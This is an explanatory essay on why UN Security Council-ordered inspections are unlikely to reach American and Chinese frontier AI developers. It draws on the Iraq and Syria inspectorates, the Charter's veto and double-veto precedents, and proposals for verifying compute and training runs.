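# Why inspection ordered by the UN Security Council cannot reach the United States and China, and what that leaves for AI oversight

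## What is a Council-created inspectorate, and what would one do about AI?

The United Nations Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. It has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly, in which every UN member has one vote, elects the other ten to two-year terms. Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, requires nine votes in favour for a decision and, unless the matter is procedural, no vote against from a permanent member. A permanent member's vote against a non-procedural decision is called a veto.

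Unlike most international bodies, the Council can give orders, because all UN members agree in Article 25 of the Charter to "accept and carry out" its decisions. Whether a Council action is binding depends mostly on which chapter of the Charter it falls under. Under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, the Council may investigate a dispute that could endanger the peace and recommend a way to settle it, but the parties can decline the recommendation. Chapter VII applies once the Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Council may then decide on measures that bind every member, such as cutting trade or communications (Article 41), and may turn to armed force if those fall short (Article 42). It does not need the target's consent. The target also cannot object that the matter is domestic, because Article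 2(7), which generally bars the UN from intervening in domestic matters, makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII.

Article 29 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council set up any subsidiary organs it finds necessary. This is only an administrative power on its own, but combined with Chapter VII, it lets the Council create a team of inspectors and oblige a state to let them in. Such a team is a Council-created inspectorate, meaning a body that the Council has set up or mandated and that the inspected state may not lawfully refuse access.

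### Inspectorates, monitoring bodies, visits and treaties

The best-known example dates from April 1991, after a military coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait. In *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted under Chapter VII, the UN Security Council decided that Iraq "shall unconditionally accept" the destruction, under international supervision, of its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. A special commission was to inspect the sites that Iraq declared and any others the commission named. Iraq had to notify the Council that it accepted these terms before the formal ceasefire took effect, but with foreign troops still on its soil, it hardly consented freely. The word "lawfully" in the definition matters because Iraq did turn inspectors away. In 1997 the Council condemned the refusals and demanded unconditional access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*,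 a compilation of the resolutions.

A monitoring body gathers information and reports to the Council, but it cannot enter a state without that state's agreement. The Council had one for Iraq too, the Sanctions Committee. It was to monitor the arms embargo and report every three months, according to an account on the legal database vLex. Resolution 687 also let the committee approve exceptions to the trade ban, but gave it no right to enter factories.

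When a Council body visits by invitation, its representatives enter the country on dates and terms agreed with the host government. Article 87 of the Charter is a close parallel, providing for periodic visits to territories under UN trusteeship "at times agreed upon with the administering authority". That power belonged to the General Assembly and the Trusteeship Council rather than the Security Council, but in both cases the host can prevent a visit by refusing to agree to a date.

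The last type, treaty-based inspection, is what most people picture when they think of weapons inspectors. A state accepts it by joining a treaty or signing an agreement with an agency. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), for instance, can send inspectors to any of its 193 member states (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). A state that has not joined has no obligations to the OPCW, and even states that have joined a treaty can stop cooperating. The same paper recounts how Russia halted American inspections of its nuclear forces in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the New START arms treaty six months later.

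These types of inspection differ in the legal basis for access, so the same agency can carry out more than one type. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) normally inspects under agreements that states have signed, and it reports violations to the Security Council. In 1991, however, the Council asked the IAEA to carry out the nuclear part of the work in Iraq, at sites on Iraq's list and any that the special commission could add. For that job, the IAEA acted as part of a Council-created inspectorate.

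### What inspectors of AI would examine

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models by running enormous quantities of data through a program on thousands of specialised chips, usually for months. Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. The chips sit in data centres that use a great deal of power. People who study AI agreements think inspection could work because training requires so much physical infrastructure.

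*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes two tasks for inspectors. They would have to check that a developer's declarations about its models and training are true. They would also have to check that the developer is doing no undeclared work, either on spare capacity in a known data centre or in an undeclared one. Examining the products on public sale would settle neither question, because a model used in secret would not be among them.

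*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes these visits in more detail. At a data centre, inspectors could match chip identifiers against a declared inventory, read logs of the chips' activity, add up the site's computing power and look for signs of tampering. At a chip factory, they could count the lithography machines, which print the circuits, to estimate the maximum number of chips the plant can make. At the developer's offices, they would review code and training records, check that the company had properly tested its models and installed the safeguards it had promised, and interview key staff.

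To test a training record, inspectors could rerun part of the declared computation and check the result against the declared one. A model test might measure how much a model would help someone acquire weapons of mass destruction, which is the example Baker and colleagues use. Security of the weights matters because anyone who copies them has the model and can run it where inspectors aren't looking. For that reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) favours keeping a model's weights in a few monitored places, protected against insiders as well as thieves. Interviews need no new technology, but they are less useful if staff can lie convincingly.

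Inspectors could count AI chips now, but establishing what the chips had computed would be much harder if a government were determined to hide it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres, chip factories and chip stores as "currently deployable", but rates the most demanding grade of audit as not yet feasible. That audit would combine short-notice visits with destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring for active deception. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that a determined state could get round the chip-based checks until there has been substantial further research.

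Hidden sites are harder still, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) ranks secret data centres as the most difficult challenge. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. It also reports that the research group Epoch AI, working from public sources, had located the buildings that house only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI was looking only for large facilities, and a state with intelligence agencies would do better, but it would still have a large gap to close.

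This explains why designers of AI agreements want inspectors to have the right to visit sites uninvited. Of the eight detailed proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits prompted by suspicion. The special commission for Iraq had much the same power because it could name sites missing from Iraq's declaration.

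### Why the access is sensitive

An inspector with enough access to verify a training run may also learn how to repeat it. Baker and colleagues list model weights, algorithms, training data and user data among the industry's secrets, and note that past verification schemes had to avoid such leaks to be politically acceptable. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would at first give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that one drawback of their plan is that sensitive information could leak.

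The secrets are also partly military. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* urges companies to build AI data centres away from sensitive military installations, so that inspecting a data centre does not expose the installation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would confine inspection to the largest clusters of chips, and Wasil, Reed and colleagues suggest giving inspectors just enough access to rule out a forbidden training run without revealing what the chips were doing. It is doubtful that a government would trust such limits. The United States once rejected a proposed method of verifying the ban on biological weapons because of concerns about proprietary information, according to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, and AI companies have at least as much to protect.

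### Why anyone would ask the Council

All eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare are for agreements between states, so the inspections would be treaty-based. Wasil, Reed and colleagues class inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers as "access-dependent", meaning that the country under suspicion has to approve them. A country that never signs such an agreement would not have to admit inspectors.

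This gap is serious for AI because one determined holdout could undo the restraint of everyone else. Scher and colleagues argue that if the United States and China stopped developing more powerful systems without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up with them, probably within a couple of years. A Chapter VII decision would close the gap in law because it binds every UN member, including those that have signed nothing about AI. Iraq, for example, had signed the Biological Weapons Convention but had not ratified it. In Resolution 687 the Council *invited* Iraq to ratify the convention, which left ratification optional, but in the next paragraph it *decided* that Iraq must accept the supervised destruction of its biological weapons.

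The Council can also establish a right to inspect more quickly than states can negotiate one. The IAEA dates from 1957, but its model agreement on inspections came only in the early 1970s. Resolution 687 gave Iraq fifteen days to declare its weapons and gave the UN Secretary-General forty-five to produce an inspection plan. In practice, Iraq was still obstructing inspectors six years later, but the legal right of access existed from the day the Council voted, without years of negotiation and ratification. That speed would be useful for AI because the technology changes so quickly.

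### The argument in four premises

One can accept all of this and still argue against relying on the Council. The argument, set out in steps below, is that the power exists but cannot reach the developers who matter most.

1. The Council has imposed inspectorates only on defeated or isolated states. *Which countries has the Council sent inspectors to?* tests this against the record.
2. The Council can create an inspectorate only if no permanent member votes against it. *Do the voting rules let the Council order an inspection of a permanent member?* looks for exceptions and ways round.
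3. American and Chinese companies develop most frontier AI. Scher and colleagues take this as given when they call the two countries the centres of most frontier development; *How much of the most advanced AI is under American and Chinese control?* checks the figures.
4. Neither the United States nor China will vote to have itself inspected. Two sections test this prediction: *What happened when inspection of a permanent member was proposed?* and *On what terms have permanent members let outside inspectors in?*

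Therefore the Council cannot inspect the leading AI developers.

The argument does not need the claim about defeated and isolated states. If the other premises hold, the conclusion follows even if the Council had once sent inspectors into a secure and well-connected country. The historical record still shows what political conditions have had to be in place before the Council used this power.

The argument requires the United States and China each to be willing to vote against inspection of its own data centres. Withholding support might not block a resolution, because a state can abstain, and the effect of an abstention depends on how the Council reads the voting rules. Even if each government voted to inspect the other, both resolutions would fail, because each would veto inspection of itself.

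Even if the United States and China became willing to accept inspection, that would not rescue the Council route. Two governments that wanted to inspect each other could sign an agreement to do so, and the inspectors would then enter by consent, not because of a Council order. Scher and colleagues imagine this willingness in their draft, under which both countries accept inspection and are the first members of the body that governs it.

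The conclusion is also limited to inspection that the Council imposes on the United States and China, where the leading developers are based. It leaves open what the Council might do about a developer in a country without a veto, a criminal or terrorist group that misuses AI, or states that stay outside an agreement once the United States and China have made one.

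## Which countries has the Council sent inspectors to?

The Security Council has created three inspectorates that gained entry to a country, two for Iraq and one for Syria. In 1991 it created a special commission, UNSCOM, which worked in Iraq alongside an Action Team from the IAEA. In 1999 it replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). In 2013 it ordered Syria to admit inspectors from the OPCW and the UN, who worked as a Joint Mission.

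The table sets these beside four bodies at or beyond the edge of the definition. Votes appear in the order for, against, abstaining.

| Body | Resolution and date | Target | Vote | Target's situation | Consent | Access | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM and IAEA Action Team | 687, April 1991 | Iraq | 12–1–2 | Defeated in war, under sanctions | Accepted as the price of a ceasefire | Declared sites and any others UNSCOM named | Inspectors left in December 1998; UNMOVIC replaced UNSCOM in 1999; IAEA mandate ended in 2007 |
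| UNMOVIC | 1284, December 1999 | Iraq | 11–0–4 | Under sanctions, bombed a year earlier | Refused until November 2002 | Any site, record or official | Inspectors left in March 2003; Council closed it in June 2007 |
| OPCW-UN Joint Mission | 2118, September 2013 | Syria | 15–0–0 | Civil war, American threat of force, Russian protection | Agreed under threat | Any site, and people important to the mission | Closed in September 2014 after removing the declared weapons |
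| Joint Investigative Mechanism | 2235, August 2015 | Syria | 15–0–0 | Civil war, Russian protection | Accepted in principle, but wanted coordination with its government | Places, people and materials, on reasonable grounds | Lapsed in November 2017 after Russian vetoes |
| Panel of Experts on North Korea | 1874, June 2009 | North Korea | 15–0–0 | Isolated, under sanctions | No | No right to enter | Lapsed in April 2024 after a Russian veto |
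| Panel of Experts on Iran | 1929, June 2010 | Iran | 12–2–1 | Under sanctions | No | No right to enter | Ended in January 2016 under the nuclear deal; states dispute whether it revived in 2025 |
| UNITAD | 2379, September 2017 | Iraq | 15–0–0 | Elected government at war with Islamic State | Yes, Iraq had asked for help | On terms agreed with Iraq | Closed in September 2024 at Iraq's request |

The Joint Investigative Mechanism is the hardest of these to classify. The UN and the OPCW ran it to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2235 (2015)* (2015), Syria had to provide access to every location, person and item that the mechanism had reasonable grounds to consider relevant, which amounts to a legal right of entry. But the mechanism investigated particular attacks after the OPCW had found that chemical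 weapons were probably involved, rather than checking whether a whole programme matched a government's declarations, as inspectors of AI would have to do. Counting it as an inspectorate would add a fourth body to the list but no new country.

The panels on North Korea and Iran were monitoring bodies in which a few specialists collected evidence of sanctions-breaking. The Council had gone further on paper in 2006. In Resolution 1718 it ordered North Korea to give the IAEA more access than its existing agreement required, and in Resolution 1737 it ordered Iran to give the agency the access it requested to settle open questions about Iran's nuclear work. On a strict reading, those orders made the IAEA a Council-created inspectorate in both countries. Neither government complied, and when IAEA inspectors did visit, they entered on terms the government had accepted.

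UNITAD, which gathered evidence of crimes by Islamic State, is the clearest case of consent. The Iraqi government asked for international help, and the Council sent a team that had to respect Iraq's sovereignty. Iraq appears in the table three times, but by 2017 its government was working with the investigators.

### What made Iraq possible

Iraq had lost a war and needed the ceasefire that Resolution 687 offered. The Council also tied the withdrawal of foreign troops from southern Iraq to the arrival of UN observers at the border. The Los Angeles Times (1991) described the terms as among the strictest measures of surrender in military history. Iraq accepted the resolution within days, although its ambassador to the UN had called it "a very bad resolution" that infringed his country's sovereignty and would not predict whether his government would accept it.

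Sanctions kept pressure on Iraq after the troops had gone. The Council had banned most trade with Iraq in August 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait. Under Resolution 687, the ban on Iraqi exports, most importantly oil, would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had met all its disarmament duties. The veto, which could block inspections, could therefore also support them, because a single permanent member could keep the sanctions in place by refusing to agree that Iraq had finished. Iraq also had to pay for the destruction of its own weapons under Resolution 699, which is included in a Congressional Research Service compilation of resolutions from the months after the war.

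Any permanent member could have vetoed these inspections, but all five voted for Resolution 687, including the Soviet Union, Iraq's main arms supplier before the war. Only Cuba voted against it, and only Ecuador and Yemen abstained.

By 1999 the permanent members no longer agreed on how to deal with Iraq. UNSCOM had uncovered a biological weapons programme that Iraq had hidden until 1995, but its inspectors left in December 1998, hours before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let them back. There were also allegations that American intelligence had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq. The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* describes the resolution that created UNMOVIC as a compromise between the United States and Britain, which wanted Iraq to complete its disarmament, and France and Russia, which wanted to lift the sanctions.

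The terms gave each camp something. The United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999) lists powers that were, if anything, broader than UNSCOM's. Inspectors could go anywhere immediately, examine any record and interview any official. Designers of AI agreements want similar access at a developer's offices. In return, the Council stated its intention to suspend sanctions once Iraq had cooperated for 120 days. It also tightened its control over the inspectors by requiring that it approve their chairman and that the staff be international civil servants from as many regions as possible.

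Those concessions prevented a veto, but China, France and Russia still abstained, as did Malaysia, which held an elected seat. China's representative complained that UNSCOM had misled the Council, and asked why Iraq would cooperate if it could see no end to the sanctions. Russia's representative said his country had not blocked this "imperfect resolution" but warned that it would not feel bound to support carrying it out by force.

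Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC's inspectors for almost three years, until November 2002, when the United States was openly preparing to invade. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors’ Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007), they carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and found no evidence that Iraq had resumed its weapons programmes. They left in mid-March 2003, days before the invasion began.

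The Council's 1999 vote gave inspectors a legal right to enter Iraq, but Iraq let them in only under the threat of war. The premise that inspectorates target "defeated or isolated" states does not separate the Council's order from Iraq's compliance. Defeat and isolation help explain why Iraq eventually obeyed, because it had few ways to resist and nobody willing to fight for it. They do not explain why the Council could give the order, which depended on how the permanent members voted.

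### Syria, a state with a protector

In 2013 Syria had not lost a war, though its government was fighting a rebellion. Western governments had imposed sanctions and the Arab League had suspended Syria's membership. But Syria still had the support of Russia, its most important backer in the Security Council, which had joined China in vetoing three draft resolutions on the conflict since 2011.

On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack on a Damascus suburb killed hundreds of civilians. The United States blamed the Syrian government and threatened air strikes. When a reporter asked John Kerry, the US Secretary of State, whether Syria could avoid them, he suggested that it could hand over its entire chemical arsenal, but added, "it can't be done, obviously". Less than a week later, he and Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, agreed on that plan, according to a press report reposted by Derechos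 Human Rights that also recalls Kerry's remark.

Washington and Moscow set the terms between themselves. Lavrov said before announcing the deal that he had not spoken to Syrian officials while negotiating it, according to the same press report. Under the agreement, which the United Nations (2013) circulated, Syria had to give inspectors the "immediate and unfettered right to inspect any and all sites".

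The website of the OPCW-UN Joint Mission in Syria recounts what followed. The two powers concluded their framework on 14 September, and on the same day Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW administers. On 27 September the OPCW's executive council adopted a plan to destroy the weapons, and the Security Council endorsed it that evening. An advance team reached Damascus on 1 October. The last of the declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014, and the Joint Mission closed that September.

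When the framework for eliminating Syria's chemical weapons appeared, The Trench's *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons*, a commentary on a disarmament website, raised the possibility of "an UNSCOM-like solution" run by the Security Council. Instead, the OPCW led the work under a treaty that Syria had joined. But in Resolution 2118, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria’s Chemical Weapons* (2013), the Council also ordered Syria to accept the inspectors and open every site to them. Syria would have had to obey that order even if it had withdrawn from the treaty.

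The order was binding even though, as Lavrov stressed, the Council had not acted under Chapter VII. The Council worded it as a decision and cited Article 25 of the Charter, and the International Court of Justice had advised in 1971 that the duty in that article is not confined to Chapter VII. Kerry accordingly told the Council that it was not up to Syria to accept or reject the inspectors. The Joint Mission therefore meets the definition of a Council-created inspectorate, although its inspectors could also rely on a treaty.

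The inspection could still be called consensual, though Syria hardly consented freely. Before the Council voted, Syria had joined the convention, invited an OPCW team and submitted a list of its weapons and facilities. Lavrov called its readiness to cooperate a precondition for success. But Syria took these steps while the United States was threatening to bomb it, and Russia, its most powerful ally, had already agreed to the terms. Syria did have more choice than Iraq had in 1991, because no foreign army was ready to march on its capital.

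Russia was still protecting Syria. American air strikes probably threatened the Syrian government more than inspectors did, so giving up the weapons was a way to protect it. In Resolution 2118 the Council decided that it would impose Chapter VII measures if Syria failed to comply, but it specified none, so any penalty would need another vote, which Russia could veto. Lavrov told the Council that violations must be "100 per cent proven".

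Syria still had protection in the Council over the next two years. The OPCW found with high confidence that someone had used chlorine as a weapon in three Syrian villages in 2014. In August 2015 the Council responded by creating the Joint Investigative Mechanism to establish who was responsible. The United States and Russia had again done most to negotiate the resolution that created it, according to Associated Press' *UN unanimously approves resolution on Syria weapons* (2015). On penalties, the Council only reaffirmed what it had decided in 2013.

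The Council also gave the mechanism a term of only one year, renewable by vote, which allowed Russia to end it later by refusing an extension. UNMOVIC, in contrast, had no expiry date. In March 2005, Iraq's new government first asked the Council to close it, but the Council did not vote to do so until June 2007. A permanent member has much more power over an inspectorate that needs regular renewal.

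### A better description of the record

The Council has imposed inspectors only on states that no permanent member chose to shield from inspection. This describes both Iraq and Syria, whereas "defeated or isolated" fits only Iraq well. Russia allowed inspection of Syria but went on shielding it from air strikes and penalties. China, France and Russia had serious objections to UNMOVIC, the inspection body for Iraq, and could each have tried to stop it by voting against it, but they chose to bargain over its terms and abstain.

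The new version of the premise is more accurate, but it is close to true by definition. If a permanent member vetoes an inspectorate, the inspectorate is never created, so a list of inspectorates could not contain a counterexample. The old version could have been proved wrong, because the Council could in principle have inspected a secure, well-connected country with the agreement of all five permanent members. The new version mostly repeats the argument's second premise, about the veto.

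The Syrian case shows that having a powerful ally does not necessarily put a country beyond the Council's reach, because the ally may be willing to negotiate over its veto. Russia had used its veto for Syria three times in two years, and then helped write the terms on which inspectors entered.

Syria's chemical disarmament is much weaker evidence that a permanent member would admit inspectors to its own territory. Russia gave up an ally's weapons, not its own secrets, and did so because a stronger military power was threatening that ally with air strikes. It is hard to see who could put comparable pressure on the United States or China, and an attempt could start a far more dangerous crisis than the one it was meant to solve. Sanctions would also be difficult, because the Council would have to vote for them and the target could veto them.

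The governments involved in 2013 did not want to set a general pattern either. The OPCW's executive council wrote into its decision that the arrangement arose from an extraordinary situation and "does not create any precedent for the future", but Kerry called the Security Council's resolution precedent-setting on the same day. Both descriptions are partly true. The Council established for the first time that any use of chemical weapons threatens international peace, but it has not since sent inspectors to another country in the same way.

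### How much two countries can prove

Three inspectorates in more than thirty years is a very small sample, and two of them are not independent of each other. UNMOVIC took over UNSCOM's duties, assets and archives, and the Council applied Iraq's existing obligations to the new body. This leaves effectively two cases for testing a general claim, Iraq in 1991 and Syria in 2013.

Neither country was a permanent member, but that alone is almost no evidence that the veto shields permanent members from inspection. Only five of today's 193 UN members are permanent members of the Council, so two countries picked at random would include none of them about 95% of the time (188/193 × 187/192).

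The claim about defeat and isolation is slightly better supported. If one country in ten were defeated or isolated at any given time, two countries picked at random would both fit that description about one time in a hundred, so the pattern would be unlikely to arise by chance. But the one-in-ten figure is only an illustration. The word "isolated" is also loose enough to fit almost any government in trouble with the Council, and a state may become isolated *because* the Council has turned against it.

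A broader count could also include the Council's 2006 orders to North Korea and Iran to open up to the IAEA, and its 2005 order that Syria cooperate unconditionally with UN investigators looking into the murder of Rafik Hariri, a former prime minister of Lebanon. The list would then cover Iraq, Syria, North Korea and Iran. All four were in serious conflict with the United States, and none was a close ally of any Western permanent member. That suggests the Council uses this power selectively, against governments that Washington wants to restrain and that Moscow and Beijing are unwilling to protect on that issue.

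Even if the Council had chosen four countries at random, it would have missed all five permanent members about nine times in ten. The record alone therefore cannot establish that the Council is unable to order inspections in the United States and China. That conclusion has to rest on the Charter's voting rules.

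## Do the voting rules let the Council order an inspection of a permanent member?

Suppose the Security Council votes on a draft resolution under Chapter VII ordering the United States to admit inspectors to its leading AI laboratories. Fourteen members vote in favour and the United States votes against. Under Article 27 of the Charter, any nine votes can carry a procedural matter, but an order to open laboratories is not procedural, so the nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". The draft therefore fails. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only in decisions under Chapter VI and Article 52(3), which concerns the settlement of local disputes through regional bodies. This draft is under Chapter VII, so the United States may vote on its own inspection.

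A single permanent member can block a draft resolution that almost every other member supports. On 20 February 2024, thirteen members voted for a draft on the Middle East and the United Kingdom abstained, but the United States vetoed it, according to the table of vetoes in Security Council Report's *The Security Council Veto*.

The Council has let decisions pass when a permanent member abstains, although the word "concurring" suggests that all five must vote in favour. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a study of the Council's practice up to 1954, counts 64 apparently non-procedural decisions that passed while at least one permanent member abstained. The International Court of Justice accepted this practice in its 1971 advisory opinion.

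Abstention matters more now than it did in the original Council, which had eleven members and needed seven votes for a decision. Only six members were elected, so the five permanent members could block any decision by abstaining together. Since the enlargement to fifteen, the ten elected members alone can supply the nine votes now needed. Portugal objected to this in 1966, after the Council had adopted a Chapter VII resolution on Southern Rhodesia with two permanent members abstaining. The United Nations' *Article 27* for 1959 to 1966, a later volume of the same work, records that a study by the UN's own lawyers did not support the objection.

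Legally, then, an order to inspect American laboratories could pass even if no permanent member voted for it. To stop it, the United States would have to attend and vote no. In 1950, the Council adopted its decisions on the war in Korea while the Soviet Union was boycotting it over who should represent China. The Soviet Union called the decisions illegal, but the other members treated its absence like an abstention. It is hard to imagine the United States or China missing a vote on the inspection of its own laboratories.

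### Could a procedural vote create the inspectorate?

The Council might avoid the veto by using Article 29, which lets it set up subsidiary organs. The Charter puts this article under the heading "Procedure", and procedural decisions can't be vetoed, so nine votes ought to be enough to create a body under it. The obstacle is a document that the great powers issued before the Council existed.

At the 1945 San Francisco conference that drafted the Charter, a sub-committee sent the sponsoring governments questions about how voting would work. The United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China replied on 7 June with a joint declaration, the San Francisco Statement, which France later endorsed. They agreed that the Council could set up the bodies it needed for its work by a procedural vote. But they argued that some decisions could start a "chain of events" that might oblige the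 Council to take enforcement measures. This chain "begins when the Council decides to make an investigation", so the veto would apply from that point. Their examples of investigation included calling for reports, hearing witnesses and sending a commission of inquiry, and inspectors of an AI laboratory would probably do all three.

Some American delegates had doubts about this. In the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Fifty-Fifth Meeting (Executive Session) of the United States Delegation* (1945), Senator Arthur Vandenberg asked why investigations should need the agreement of all the great powers. Leo Pasvolsky, who was negotiating the text, replied that the other three sponsors and France had already answered that question. The delegates were also unsure how long the agreement would last. Edward Stettinius, the Secretary of State, told one delegate that the Statement would bind the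 United States for all time. Later in the meeting, he told Vandenberg that commitments made at Yalta, where the wartime leaders had agreed on the voting formula, would end once the UN was running.

In the Statement, the four governments also wrote that settling a disagreement over whether a matter was procedural would require the votes of all the permanent members. A permanent member could therefore use a "double veto", first voting against treating a proposal as procedural and then voting against the proposal itself.

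The Soviet Union used the double veto on 24 May 1948, when the Council was considering a sub-committee to hear evidence about the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. Eight members voted to treat the matter as procedural, two voted against and one abstained. The Council's French president cited the San Francisco Statement and ruled that the Soviet vote had made the matter non-procedural. Four elected members challenged his ruling, arguing that the Statement did not bind them. Six members voted to overrule him, one fewer than they needed. The proposal to create the sub-committee then received nine votes in favour and two against, but failed because the Soviet vote against it was a veto.

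The president had so much influence because, under rule 30 of the Council's rules of procedure, a ruling stands unless the members overrule it. The presidency rotates monthly, so the result can depend on which member presides. In September 1950 a British president used the same rule to defeat a double veto. The Council had voted to invite the People's Republic of China to a debate on Taiwan. The Republic of China, which still held China's seat, voted against treating the invitation as procedural. The president declared it procedural anyway and put the objection to a vote. According to the United Nations study, no member voted for or against him or abstained, so his ruling stood. But this case was easier than Czechoslovakia because the San Francisco Statement lists some invitations as procedural matters.

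#### Laos, 1959

In September 1959 the government of Laos accused North Vietnam of aggression and asked the UN for an emergency force. Months earlier, according to Time's *Soothing Syrup*, the American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, had told his staff to search the Council's old proceedings for a model of a resolution that no one could veto. The United States, Britain and France proposed a sub-committee of four Council members: Argentina, Italy, Japan and Tunisia. The sponsors avoided the word "investigation" and asked the sub-committee to examine the statements made to the Council, receive further statements and "conduct such inquiries as it may determine necessary".

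The UN Security Council's *848th Meeting* (1959) records that on the evening of 7 September the Soviet representative, Sobolev, asked for a vote on whether the draft was procedural. Ten members said it was and the Soviet Union said it was not. Under the San Francisco Statement, the single Soviet vote should have been decisive. The Council's president, Egidio Ortona of Italy, ruled instead that the draft fell under Article 29 and was procedural. Nobody asked for a vote on his ruling, and the draft passed by ten votes to one. Sobolev said the resolution was illegal and bound no one.

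Sobolev cited as precedents two commissions that single vetoes had defeated, one on the Greek border incidents in 1946 and one to supervise a Council decision on Indonesia in 1947. He argued that an inquiry was an investigation whatever its sponsors called it. Pierson Dixon, for Britain, answered that the Council was only asking some of its own members to help with its work. He thought the double veto was meant for cases of real doubt, and that Article 29 left no doubt here. Ortona added that no other document could override the Charter, and that the sub-committee "should not itself conduct investigations or make recommendations".

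Sobolev's reading of the San Francisco Statement was stronger, since its sponsors counted hearing witnesses as part of an investigation. Ortona's ruling is easier to defend if the limit he set on the sub-committee is treated as binding, but that limit also shows how little power a body created this way has.

The sub-committee accepted that it would receive facts from the government concerned and not seek them on its own initiative. In its report, quoted in *The Question of Laos and the Double Veto in the Security Council* (1960), a comment in an American law journal, it called this task an "inquiry". In practice it went further, visiting the sites of the alleged attacks and hearing 41 witnesses, 40 of whom said that the attackers had support from North Vietnamese territory. It could not clearly establish whether regular North Vietnamese troops had crossed the border. Laos had asked for help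 and was willing to show its evidence, but the resolution did not require North Vietnam, the accused state, to admit anyone or hand over anything.

A sub-committee on American AI could follow the same model. It could collect statements from governments and former employees, study satellite images and report to the Council. That might be useful, but it would only be monitoring. The most important part of a draft would be a requirement that a company open its data centres or show its training records, and the argument that succeeded in 1959, that the Council was merely organising its own work, would not cover that requirement.

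Even the weaker body would need nine votes and a Council president willing to rule against a permanent member. A Russian proposal for a commission to investigate the United States failed to get nine votes in 2022. In the 1959 Laos case, the sponsors had every vote but one. The United Nations volume records no other contested vote on a fact-finding body in the seven years to August 1966, so Laos looks more like an exception than the start of a settled practice. The Laos precedent would still embarrass the United States, which would have to explain why an argument it used against the Soviet Union did not apply to itself.

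The Council can also use a procedural vote to send a question to the General Assembly. In September 1960, after a veto blocked a resolution on the Congo, the Council called an emergency session of the Assembly by eight votes to two, with one abstention. One of the two opposing votes came from a permanent member, which argued that its vote should have counted as a veto. An emergency session called this way could debate and recommend the inspection of American laboratories, but it could not order the United States to let inspectors in.

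### Must the accused country abstain?

Article 27(3) stops a country from judging its own case by requiring it to abstain, but the other permanent members keep their vetoes. If another government brought a dispute with the United States to the Council, and the Council acted under Chapter VI, the United States would have to abstain. Britain or France could still veto the resolution to protect it, and Russia could do the same for China.

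The duty to abstain applies only to a party to a dispute. Article 34 of the Charter lets the Council investigate either a dispute or a "situation" that might lead to international friction, and a situation has no parties in this sense. If Brazil accused an American company's AI system of disabling Brazil's power grid, and the United States denied it, there would be a good case for calling that a dispute between the two countries. General alarm at how quickly American companies were developing AI would look more like a situation, so the United States could vote.

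The Charter does not say who decides whether a matter is a dispute. In February 1946 Syria and Lebanon complained about France and the United Kingdom, which denied that there was a dispute. Some members wanted to settle the point by a procedural vote, because otherwise a permanent member could veto the finding that a dispute existed and so escape the duty to abstain. France and the United Kingdom agreed to abstain voluntarily, and the members voted "without taking any formal decision" on the rule, according to the United Nations study.

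The Council's choice of legal basis can also remove the duty to abstain. In February 1947 it was considering a sub-committee to examine evidence in Britain's dispute with Albania over incidents in the Corfu Channel. The president ruled that creating the sub-committee did not fall under Chapter VI, so Britain voted. Later that year Britain abstained on other proposals about Corfu and in a dispute with Egypt. The ruling shows why the two ways round the veto are hard to combine. If creating a fact-finding body is a procedural matter, the accused country may vote but cannot veto it, whereas if the body is a Chapter VI investigation, the accused must abstain but any other permanent member can veto it.

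Members have often resisted the duty to abstain. In 1951 Egypt argued that five members, including the United States, Britain and France, should abstain on a complaint about its restrictions on shipping in the Suez Canal, because they had made similar complaints themselves. The five replied that only Egypt and Israel, which had brought the case, were parties, and all five voted for the resolution. Had they abstained, the Council could not have reached the seven votes it then needed.

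The United Nations volume records only one abstention under this rule between 1959 and 1966, by Argentina in June 1960. Argentina had complained that Adolf Eichmann, a Nazi official living there, had been taken to Israel in violation of its sovereignty. The resolution passed without Argentina's vote. Argentina gave up little by abstaining, because it had proposed the resolution and, as an elected member, had no veto.

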